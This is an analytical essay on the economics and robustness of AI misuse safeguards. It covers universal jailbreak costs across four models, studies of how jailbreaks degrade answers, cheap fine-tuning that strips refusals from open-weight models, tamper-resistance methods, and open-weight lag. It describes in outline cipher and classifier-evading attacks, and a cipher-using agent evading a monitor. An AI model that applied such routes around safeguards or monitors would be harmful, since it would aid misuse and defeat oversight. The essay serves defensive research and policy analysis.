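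These times don't show how long an ordinary attacker would need. The institute's staff are specialists, and it expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Companies have also given them unusual help. In one collaboration, OpenAI provided unreleased versions of its safeguards, let the testers read its monitoring model's reasoning, and switched off some of its enforcement, so account bans may not have slowed them down.

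Results from 2026 don't show another 40-fold increase. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what may be the same test, in which one jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 documentation that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. The seven-hour result was for biology, so the comparison is loose. Even so, experts still seem to need only a few hours to get past well-funded safeguards in at least one dangerous subject.

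### Having the means and paying for them

In July 2026, Gleave's nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a direct comparison of four companies' closed models. The team combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 assembled by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, which were cyberattacks and four kinds of weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive).

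| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The lower bound of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and applies only if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so the zeros don't contradict the institute's success against GPT-5.6. The ranking also counts only successful attacks, so a model that refused every chemistry question would do well in that subject even though it would be useless to chemists.

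All four companies run their models as a service and could use every measure described above. Timm and colleagues say that the weaker two could close the gaps with defences that other developers have already publicly described and deployed. A newer model isn't necessarily better protected. In the expert-guided attacks, xAI's older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biology and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects. FAR.AI concludes in its summary that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." That is too strong for adaptive attacks, which still beat the best defences, but it fairly describes the difference between $58 and $14,000.

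The choice costs money. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. A leading developer can easily afford this, and Anthropic's probe has made it cheap to screen every request. The developer must also pay for skilled staff, repeated rounds of human testing and keeping classifiers up to date.

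Losing customers may worry a developer more than the cost of computing. OpenAI estimates that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but acknowledges that they can also interfere with harmless work. When the safeguards block a request, the user can retry it on a less capable model. This is a sensible compromise, but some honest customers still don't get the capability they came for, and they might switch to a rival with looser safeguards.

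Better training can reduce this conflict. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often. If outside tests confirm both results, Astra is better protected without being more annoying to use. OpenAI credits new training techniques, and the figures don't show how much Astra's greater capability contributed.

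Developers have a stronger commercial reason to prevent prompt injection than misuse. A customer whose assistant leaks its files will probably complain or leave, but the victims of a cyberattack planned with a chatbot may never have been the developer's customers. Governments can supply some of the missing incentive to prevent misuse. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of cyber tasks. Losing sales of its best model would cost a developer far more than a million dollars of testing would.

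Without such pressure, a developer that pays for strong safeguards protects its own model but may do little for the public. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers who fail with one model can try another. If any of the four models would serve an attacker's purpose, the attacker need pay only the lowest price, $58, however much Anthropic or OpenAI spends on its own safeguards.

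## How much is a jailbroken model worth as capability rises?

A $58 jailbreak is useful to an attacker only if the answers it produces are good enough. A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing but leave it unable to answer well. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax.

Defenders once had reason to hope that the jailbreak tax, the capability a model loses when jailbroken, would limit harm. As safeguards improve, simple jailbreaks stop working and attackers turn to elaborate ones, such as writing the request in a cipher or burying it in a long fictional scenario. If elaborate jailbreaks made the model worse at chemistry or programming, better safeguards would stop most attacks and worsen the answers from the rest.

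### Early evidence for the tax

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave the hope some support, finding that many published jailbreaks were much less useful than their reported success rates suggested. One paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

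A model gives useful help only if it is willing and able, so the researchers separately tested how jailbreaks affect ability. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had already removed its safety training, and on GPT-4o answering harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to make the answers worse. But an attacker who tried every jailbreak and kept the best answer to each request would have scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three ordinary models they tested. The score measures how specific and convincing an answer is, so a high-scoring answer could still be wrong.

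Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, checked whether the answers were right. They made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the results. Their measure is

tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy,

where jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered. The tax reached 92% for one jailbreak on maths and was close to zero for others, with no clear link to how often the jailbreak worked. It was also no lower for larger models, from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

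### Anthropic's test on stronger models

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the jailbreak tax falls as models become more capable. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, and also tested the strongest model, Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role-play and gibberish strings.

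The models answered multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, hazardous biology, virology, laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. Because a determined attacker would try different ways of asking, the researchers tested ten prompting strategies with each jailbreak and kept the best result. They did the same for the baseline, which had no jailbreak. The table shows the results averaged over the five benchmarks.

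| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with a jailbreak | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

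The last two columns are different measures. A fall in accuracy from 60% to 40% is a loss of 20 points but a relative loss of a third. The jailbreak tax is the relative loss, averaged here over the benchmarks. The attacker probably cares most about the accuracy that remains, which rose by 36 points from the weakest configuration to the strongest, compared with 22 points for the models without a jailbreak. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

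Two-thirds of the points that the strongest configuration lost came from the DNA cloning benchmark. Its average relative loss on the other four benchmarks was about 3.5%. The cloning results also show why the tax is a poor measure of what an attacker gets. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on this benchmark from 76% to 97% without a jailbreak and from 63% to 73% with one. The tax, or relative loss, therefore rose from 17% to 25%, but an attacker would prefer the version with maximum thinking because it is more accurate when jailbroken.

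Multiple-choice questions also understate the tax, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. On the hazardous biology questions, which have four options, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. If guessing accounts for 25 points of each score, the relative loss in the remaining points is 47%. The same correction raises the strongest configuration's loss only from 2.3% to 3.2%. The tax on weak models may therefore be higher than the table suggests, which would mean the tax falls more steeply as capability rises.

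It isn't clear why Nikolić and colleagues found no decline. Their largest model scored about the same on hazardous biology as Haiku 4.5, the weakest of Anthropic's five, so the decline may start with more capable models than they tested. The jailbreaks also differed. Some of the most damaging in the earlier study used another language model to rewrite the request, and even a more capable target can't recover information lost in the rewriting. Anthropic's jailbreaks all used fixed templates, which left the original question recoverable.

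### Why stronger models lose less

Zhu and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a more capable model can follow a jailbreak's complicated framing and still do the task. With a cipher, for example, the model has to decode the question before it can answer. In transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but generally reduced the accuracy of Sonnet 4 and later models by less than 10%.

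Other results fit this explanation. Jailbreaks that added more text to the question tended to cause larger losses, and how unusual the text was had no significant effect after controlling for length. The best prompting strategy also changed with model ability. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking most often did best when told to decode the whole message first. The weaker Haiku 4.5 apparently couldn't make use of that extra step, and most often did best when it answered immediately.

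If framing causes the loss of ability, a jailbreak that leaves the question unchanged should cause very little loss. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, nearly does this. It searches for a string that misleads the classifier when placed before the question, and the main model can mostly ignore that string. The strongest configuration lost about 2% of its accuracy under this attack.

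Zhu and colleagues examined 135 strings from one run of the search and found that those that misled the classifier most did no more damage to the model's answers than the others. They therefore found no evidence that a better classifier would force this kind of attack to use more disruptive strings. However, they tested only one model and one benchmark, so a different classifier might still have that effect.

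### Where the losses are still large

Jailbroken models lost more performance on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on graduate-level science, where reasoning before answering helped most, and 12.0% on hazardous biology, where it hardly helped. Zhu and colleagues suggest that following the jailbreak competes with the reasoning the task needs, and that small errors then build up over many steps. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the five benchmarks can't establish it because they also differ in length and subject.

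The losses were much larger when the model worked as an agent. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out open-ended biology research, using tools and delegating work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40.0% on average, from a baseline of 58.6%. The same model had lost 8% to 15% on the single questions.

An agent that received a coded instruction would normally decode it once and then work in plain language, which a monitor could read. So the researchers told the agent to keep using the cipher throughout, and most of the ciphers made it much worse at its job. The agent still slipped back into plain language in about a quarter to three-quarters of its turns, depending on the cipher. A developer that monitors an agent's whole run can therefore make an attacker choose between poor work and a high chance of detection, at least with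 the attacks tried so far.

The 40% is an average over attacks that nobody had optimised for agents. One simple cipher reduced performance by only 1.7%, though a monitor could probably learn to read it. Boundary Point Jailbreaking did badly, apparently because part of its template overrode the agent's instructions, and Zhu and colleagues expect an attacker could correct this. The test included only one model, so it provides no evidence on whether the agentic tax falls as capability rises.

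The main results are also limited to five Anthropic models and to harmless questions that stood in for requests about biological weapons. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past current classifiers, so the 7.7% loss mainly describes attacks that a developer would block anyway. The loss from the few that work matters more, and it was smaller for Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

### What halving the success rate achieves

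The rough calculation at the start multiplied an attack's chance of success by what a success is worth. The tax makes it possible to split the second part into the model's normal ability and the share of it that survives:

expected payoff = success rate × share of ability retained × baseline score.

Suppose that 10% of attacks succeed on an older model with a baseline score of 60, and 5% succeed on a newer model with a baseline of 85. These numbers are invented, but the Anthropic study provides real figures for the share of its baseline score a model retains when jailbroken, which is 66.9% for Haiku 4.5 and 92.3% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Using those shares for the older and newer model, the attacker's expected payoff per attempt is 10% × 66.9% × 60 = 4.0 on the older model and 5% × 92.3% × 85 = 3.9 on the newer one. The payoff hardly changes even though the developer has halved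 the success rate.

The higher baseline and the lower tax contribute about equally to this. If the tax had stayed at the older model's level, the newer model's payoff would have been 2.8, so the developer would have kept over half the benefit of its work.

In the study's averages, jailbroken accuracy rises from 40.8% in the weakest configuration to 76.5% in the strongest. A developer that moved from one to the other would have to cut the jailbreak success rate by 47% to keep the attacker's payoff from rising. The best-protected developers may well have managed that, since Anthropic's testers found about a quarter as many serious vulnerabilities per query in its newest classifier system as in its older design. If a company releases a stronger model with the same safeguards as before, the attacker gets the full increase in payoff.

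### From benchmark points to harm

Benchmark points are a poor measure of harm and can understate or overstate it. A dangerous project may need many correct answers in a row. Suppose it needs ten, one jailbreak unlocks all of them, and any error ruins the project. In the example above, the jailbroken older model answers about 40% of questions correctly and the newer one about 78%. If errors are independent, the chance of ten correct answers is about 0.01% for the older model and 9% for the newer one. The score nearly doubles, but the chance of completing the project rises roughly 800-fold. Real attackers can check answers and try again, so the true difference would probably be much smaller.

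A correct answer may still add nothing to what an attacker could find in a textbook, or the attacker may lack the materials and laboratory skill to use it. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, scores answers separately on whether someone could carry them out and on how much new risk they add. Its developers adopted this approach after experts who gave each answer a single harm score often disagreed, apparently because they weighed these two factors differently.

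The safety evaluation *FUSE* (2026) also keeps these parts separate. It reports how often a model fails to comply, how severe the harm is when it does comply, and the expected harm from both combined. If a developer published all three, readers could see whether a fall in successful attacks had offset a rise in severity.

A jailbreak's value also depends on what the attacker could do without it. Suppose the attacker already has a model that scores 50 and doesn't refuse, perhaps an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Jailbreaking the older model would then gain them nothing, because it would score only 40. The newer model would score 78, which is 28 points better than what they have. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time would therefore be worth about 1.4 points per attempt, even though the developer halved the success rate.

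None of this applies easily to prompt injection. Someone who hijacks an assistant to steal a customer file needs it to find and send the file, which may take little reasoning. The attacker's gain depends mainly on which files the assistant can open, and exam scores don't measure that.

### One jailbreak, many uses

Calculating the payoff per attempt also means treating every use of a jailbreak as a new attempt that might fail. A universal jailbreak is closer to a "recipe" for getting harmful and accurate information again and again, as Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's work on these attacks, puts it in *State of Jailbreaks*. Halving the success rate then only about doubles the number of attempts needed to find the jailbreak. If the attacker uses it 1,000 times, the extra attempts hardly matter, and each use is worth nearly twice as much on the newer model.

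Reusing a jailbreak also spreads the cost of finding it over more answers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $14,000 as the lower bound on that cost for the two best-protected models. At that price, a jailbreak that produced 10,000 answers before the developer fixed it would cost $1.40 per answer.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models how reuse affects risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In the paper's model, the expected damage is the number of people who attempt something harmful, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success. That chance rises with the time someone puts in, and safeguards work by making the attempt take longer. For example, if someone needs 300 answers and can use ten a day, the project takes 30 days without safeguards.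 If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, reaching the same chance of success takes 90 days, and many people would give up.

Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, the extra 60 days nearly disappear for everyone. Clymer and colleagues assume there is no jailbreak tax, meaning that such a jailbreak gives the same answers as unrestricted access. This assumption was cautious in 2025, and for single questions it now looks close to the truth. Zhu and colleagues likewise advise developers not to count on the tax in their safety cases.

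In one simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk didn't pass the developer's limit until three months after the jailbreak appeared, because attackers needed time to finish their projects. A developer that could fix the flaw or restrict access within a month would have acted in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

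## What is left of trained defences once the weights are public?

Someone with a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing. This safeguard removal only has to happen once. Anyone using the altered copy can then ask a plain question, without the ciphers and stories used in jailbreaks, which make a model's answers worse.

### Why refusals come off and ability stays

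A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Safety training comes later, is much shorter, and teaches the model to refuse certain requests, but whatever the model learned about chemistry or programming is still in the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. The abilities seem to have changed, but a little more fine-tuning can bring them back.

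Removing a model's refusals takes much less work than adding knowledge. Teaching a model virology takes a large amount of text about virology, but a model that already knows the subject needs only enough examples to change how it responds, because it can already write the answer. A more capable model has more knowledge for its refusals to protect, but that doesn't make the refusals harder to remove.

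### What removal costs

In early experiments, removing safety training cost very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, who compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, using the company's own fine-tuning service and paying less than $0.20. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites another group that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

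Both models are now old, but later findings are no better for developers. Gomes reports that the UK AI Security Institute still considered protections against tampering inadequate in 2025, because a few dozen examples could remove a safeguard within minutes.

Retraining a larger model costs more. But even if removing the trained defences from a leading model cost a thousand times the $200 it cost for Llama 2, the total would be $200,000, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues say it costs to develop such a model.

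The low price of removing refusals would matter less if removal ruined the model. Panfilov and colleagues had to check whether it did, because they removed the refusals from all 22 attacking models before the experiment described earlier. They used about 1,500 harmful examples for most of the models and did all the retraining on one server with eight data-centre chips. They then compared each retrained model with its original on MMLU-Pro, school-level maths problems, and a test of how exactly it follows instructions. The table gives the scores of six models before and after removal.

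| Model | MMLU-Pro | Maths problems | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63% → 62% | 93% → 90% | 75% → 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% → 59% | 91% → 93% | 67% → 67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 57% → 56% | 90% → 87% | 66% → 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% → 40% | 76% → 71% | 50% → 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21% → 20% | 23% → 15% | 32% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16% → 15% | 33% → 21% | 21% → 22% |

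No model's MMLU-Pro score changed by more than 4 points, and the average fell by about 0.4. Scores on the exam's biology questions, which are closer to the misuse that worries developers, also changed by at most 4 points. The models got worse at following instructions, losing about 7 points on average and 18 at worst.

Qwen2.5 72B kept about 98% of its exam score, while the strongest Claude configuration in Zhu and colleagues' study kept about 92% under a typical jailbreak, although the tests differ, so the comparison is loose. Attacks on a model that no longer refuses also succeed nearly 100% of the time. Under the payoff formula from the last section, the attacker therefore gets nearly the model's full baseline score on every request, and that score rises as better models are released.

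The loss in following instructions could matter more for an agent, which has to carry out many steps as told, and exam scores wouldn't measure it. But this loss isn't a dependable obstacle to attackers, because they can choose which model to use, and Llama 3.3 70B lost nothing on the instruction-following test.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that refusals were easier to remove from larger models. Models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters were the hardest, and often produced incoherent or repetitive text afterwards. The researchers don't know why, and they noticed this while preparing attacker models, not in a controlled test of how hard removal is. If the pattern holds more generally, it is bad for developers of open-weight models. Larger models needed fewer examples to become robust in Howe and colleagues' experiments, but their refusals may also be easier to remove.

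### Making safeguards last

Tamper resistance is how much retraining a safeguard can withstand. Most attempts to add it come after pretraining. One common approach, unlearning, trains a model to suppress what it knows about a dangerous subject, so that even someone who removes its refusals can get little information about that subject from it.

Unlearning has held up badly. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that reversed it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results, with the best methods withstanding several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when tested by researchers other than their inventors.

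Some of these figures count examples and others count training steps. In each step, the model learns from a batch of examples. With batches of 16, 100 examples would fill about six steps, while 300 steps would use 4,800 examples, or a smaller set repeatedly. The studies also attacked different safeguards, so some may really be much tougher than others. But even several hundred steps is a small amount of training.

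Some of these safeguards can fail without an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics. The method had done well in earlier comparisons of tamper resistance, but its protection quickly wore off when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopaedia text. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents might remove the safeguard without meaning to.

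### Leaving the knowledge out

If safety training hides knowledge without deleting it, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a large training collection and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A simple search for listed terms cleared more than 90% of the documents. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the rest. In another, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

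To measure what the models knew, the researchers used a public set of biology questions that are harmless but close to what a weapons project would require. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original set, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, where the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce performance in other subjects.

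The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted throughout. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer, so the paper reports a more than tenfold improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

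An attack's cost can still be small after a tenfold increase. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. It used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. The experiment shows that $100 of retraining doesn't undo the filtering in a model of this size, but it doesn't show what $10,000 would do. However, a real attacker would also have to collect suitable text, which the researchers already had.

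Attackers can also get around filtering without retraining the model. When the researchers gave a filtered model the summary of a relevant paper, it could answer questions about the contents. They point out that anyone able to find such a document could read it themselves. This argument is strong for a single fact but weaker for a project that requires understanding and combining a hundred papers. More capable models are likely to be better at that work, so filtering may protect less as models improve, even if it remains just as hard to undo.

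Circuit breaking helped by making the filtered model worse at using dangerous material in its prompt. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied such material. To go further than filtering, they also trained models on false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

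How well filtering training data works also depends on the subject. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update says that filtering may work better against complicated harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive writing. Filtering out material that helps with cyberattacks is also commercially difficult, because customers pay for the same coding ability that helps an attacker. A developer can leave out a good deal of virology and still sell an excellent coding assistant, but it can't leave out programming.

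Nobody has publicly shown that any of these methods makes a frontier model tamper-resistant. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered version answered half of the benchmark questions correctly, and did not try to match the best models of similar size. They noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but that none had published precise details of what they removed or whether it worked. A year later, in July 2026, Bengio and colleagues' *Singapore Consensus* called filtering the hardest safeguard to strip out, citing the same experiment, but added that researchers don't yet understand which capabilities it works for or how to do it well at scale. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that the filter let through, and an experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters can't rule that out.

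### Testing the model at its worst

A developer can also assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and test how dangerous it would be without them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI used some of the tamper-resistance techniques on these models. It then reported that versions it had fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

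This is a better test for an open-weight model than a count of refusals, because it measures what a malicious user would have. However, a good result shows mainly that the model isn't capable enough to be very dangerous. A later open-weight model that was much better at biology could fail the same test however well OpenAI had trained it to refuse. The result also depends on how hard OpenAI's own staff tried to retrain the model. A year after release, someone may find a better way to retrain the same weights, and OpenAI will no longer be able to withdraw them.

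Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that developers should therefore act on signs of dangerous capability earlier when they plan to publish the weights than they would with a closed model, where monitoring and restricted access can reduce some of the risk. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so would have to follow the recommendation itself.

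Few developers run worst-case tests, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, and researchers haven't settled how to estimate the worst case rigorously. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) criticise Meta for releasing its most advanced open-weight models without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

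### Misusers and honest deployers

Trained refusals are a minor obstacle to someone who has the weights and wants to misuse the model, though they still stop people who lack the skill or motivation to remove them. The largest open-weight models also take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But once one person has retrained a model and shared it, others can use it without knowing how to retrain anything, much as they could use a universal jailbreak that the developer couldn't fix.

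Bengio and colleagues report in the 2025 update that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also cite analyses that found many open-weight models fine-tuned specifically to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

An honest deployer is in a much better position. It can put a classifier in front of the model, and an outsider who sends the model an email can't switch that classifier off. The deployer also has no reason to remove the resistance to prompt injection that the developer trained in. So if more capable models do learn more from this training, deployers of open-weight models can keep the benefit.

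Firms that fine-tune an open-weight model may weaken its trained defences by accident. Many choose these models because they can fine-tune them on their own data, and Tse and colleagues warn that harmless, commonly used datasets can erode a model's safety training. Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often don't detect this. The evidence concerns safety training in general and doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection, but that resistance also comes from fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning could plausibly weaken it too. A firm that adapts a model should repeat its prompt injection tests afterwards, an expense that a customer of a closed service can leave to the provider.

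The larger problem is that outsiders can practise attacks on the same weights, as the agents in *Claudini* did with Meta-SecAlign. If a deployer fine-tunes the model and keeps its version private, the public weights match the target less closely, but attacks developed on them may still work.

Filtering training data doesn't prevent prompt injection, because a model can follow an injected instruction to forward a customer file without any knowledge that a developer would think of removing. Robustness training does help the deployer, but a misuser can easily remove it. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs filtering as well, since it is the most durable safeguard against misuse.

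### The argument over open release

Bengio and colleagues urge caution about open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards more easily than in closed models and nobody oversees what they do next. Toh and Jain add that a safety evaluation covers only one set of weights. Other people then fine-tune the model, merge it with others or connect it to tools, and nobody has to test the results before using them, so a modified version can fail tests that the original passed.

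Defenders of open release reply that closed models have the same weakness, as the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. Gomes argues that restricting downloads does nothing about this problem for any model whose provider sells fine-tuning. He says EU rules don't cover it well either, because someone who alters a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little computing to qualify as significant.

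Closed developers have more ways to deal with this weakness. They can decline to sell fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues' list of access levels gives GPT-5 as a model that customers can fine-tune and Claude 4 as one that they can only query. Toh and Jain point out that a provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and revoke the customer's access. A job with ten examples could be hard to notice among thousands of ordinary jobs, but the customer never receives the weights, so the provider can still screen the altered model's answers and delete the model later. Qi and colleagues' result shows that a closed model's trained refusals can be as fragile as an open one's, but not that the two are equally exposed to misuse.

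Gomes also argues that restriction moves risk elsewhere. Most countries can't train leading models, since the United States alone has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. He expects that people who lose access to open-weight models will turn to informal channels or to providers in other jurisdictions, where there is less oversight. As evidence, he cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both show people evading restrictions, but neither is about model weights or shows that restriction increased the overall risk.

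His own solution is to build controls into the chips, which could log training runs and limit computing for users who don't prove what they are running. But as he points out, removing safeguards takes almost no computing, so a limit low enough to catch a $200 job would also catch a great deal of legitimate work.

The losses to defenders and researchers from keeping weights private are easier to establish. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can inspect open-weight models, adapt them and run them on their own machines while they respond to an attack, without depending on a few providers. Hospitals and law firms can use these models while keeping sensitive records on their own premises. Researchers need the weights for many studies of how models work inside. Much of the evidence on robustness also comes from open-weight models. Howe and colleagues used them in their training experiments,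 and all 22 of Panfilov and colleagues' attacker models were open-weight. If developers had kept all those weights private, they would know more than anyone else about how well their defences work.

The danger a release adds, which Bengio and colleagues call its marginal risk, depends on what people can already download. Even a dangerous model adds very little if it is no better than existing open-weight models. But small additions accumulate. If each release made an attacker 5% more capable than the last, ten releases would make the attacker 63% more capable, though none would look important on its own.

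Several proposals fall between openness and restriction. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weights only if they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Toh and Jain would have regulators sort models into three tiers, with open weights for educational models and no public downloads of frontier ones. Both schemes depend heavily on testing what a model can do after someone has tried to strip its safeguards. Until more developers run such tests and outsiders can check them, regulators would largely have to trust what developers say about their models.

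The same reasoning applies to closed models if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would lack developers' commercial and legal reasons for restraint. They cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A stolen model could be more dangerous than an equally capable open-weight model, because its developer may have relied on classifiers and account monitoring, which stay on the company's servers, and so had less reason to filter the training data.

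## How long does a closed developer's lead protect anyone?

The capability gap protects a closed model only while its attackers are limited to weaker models. For attackers who rely on downloadable models, that protection ends when someone publishes the weights of a model as capable as the target. Researchers can measure the delay by matching each new open-weight model to an equally capable closed model and comparing their release dates.

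The delay also matters for the security of ordinary software. If a leading closed model is very good at breaking into computer systems, its developer has some control over who can use it for that until a downloadable model is as good.

### Measured delays

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when no available model was significantly better. The average score gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

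This rule favors open-weight models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average delay rose from four months to six. A cautious developer would plan around four months, since that is when a match becomes plausible. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open-weight models don't seem to be narrowing the gap in general ability.

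In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyberattacks alone, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, at levels from novice to expert. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

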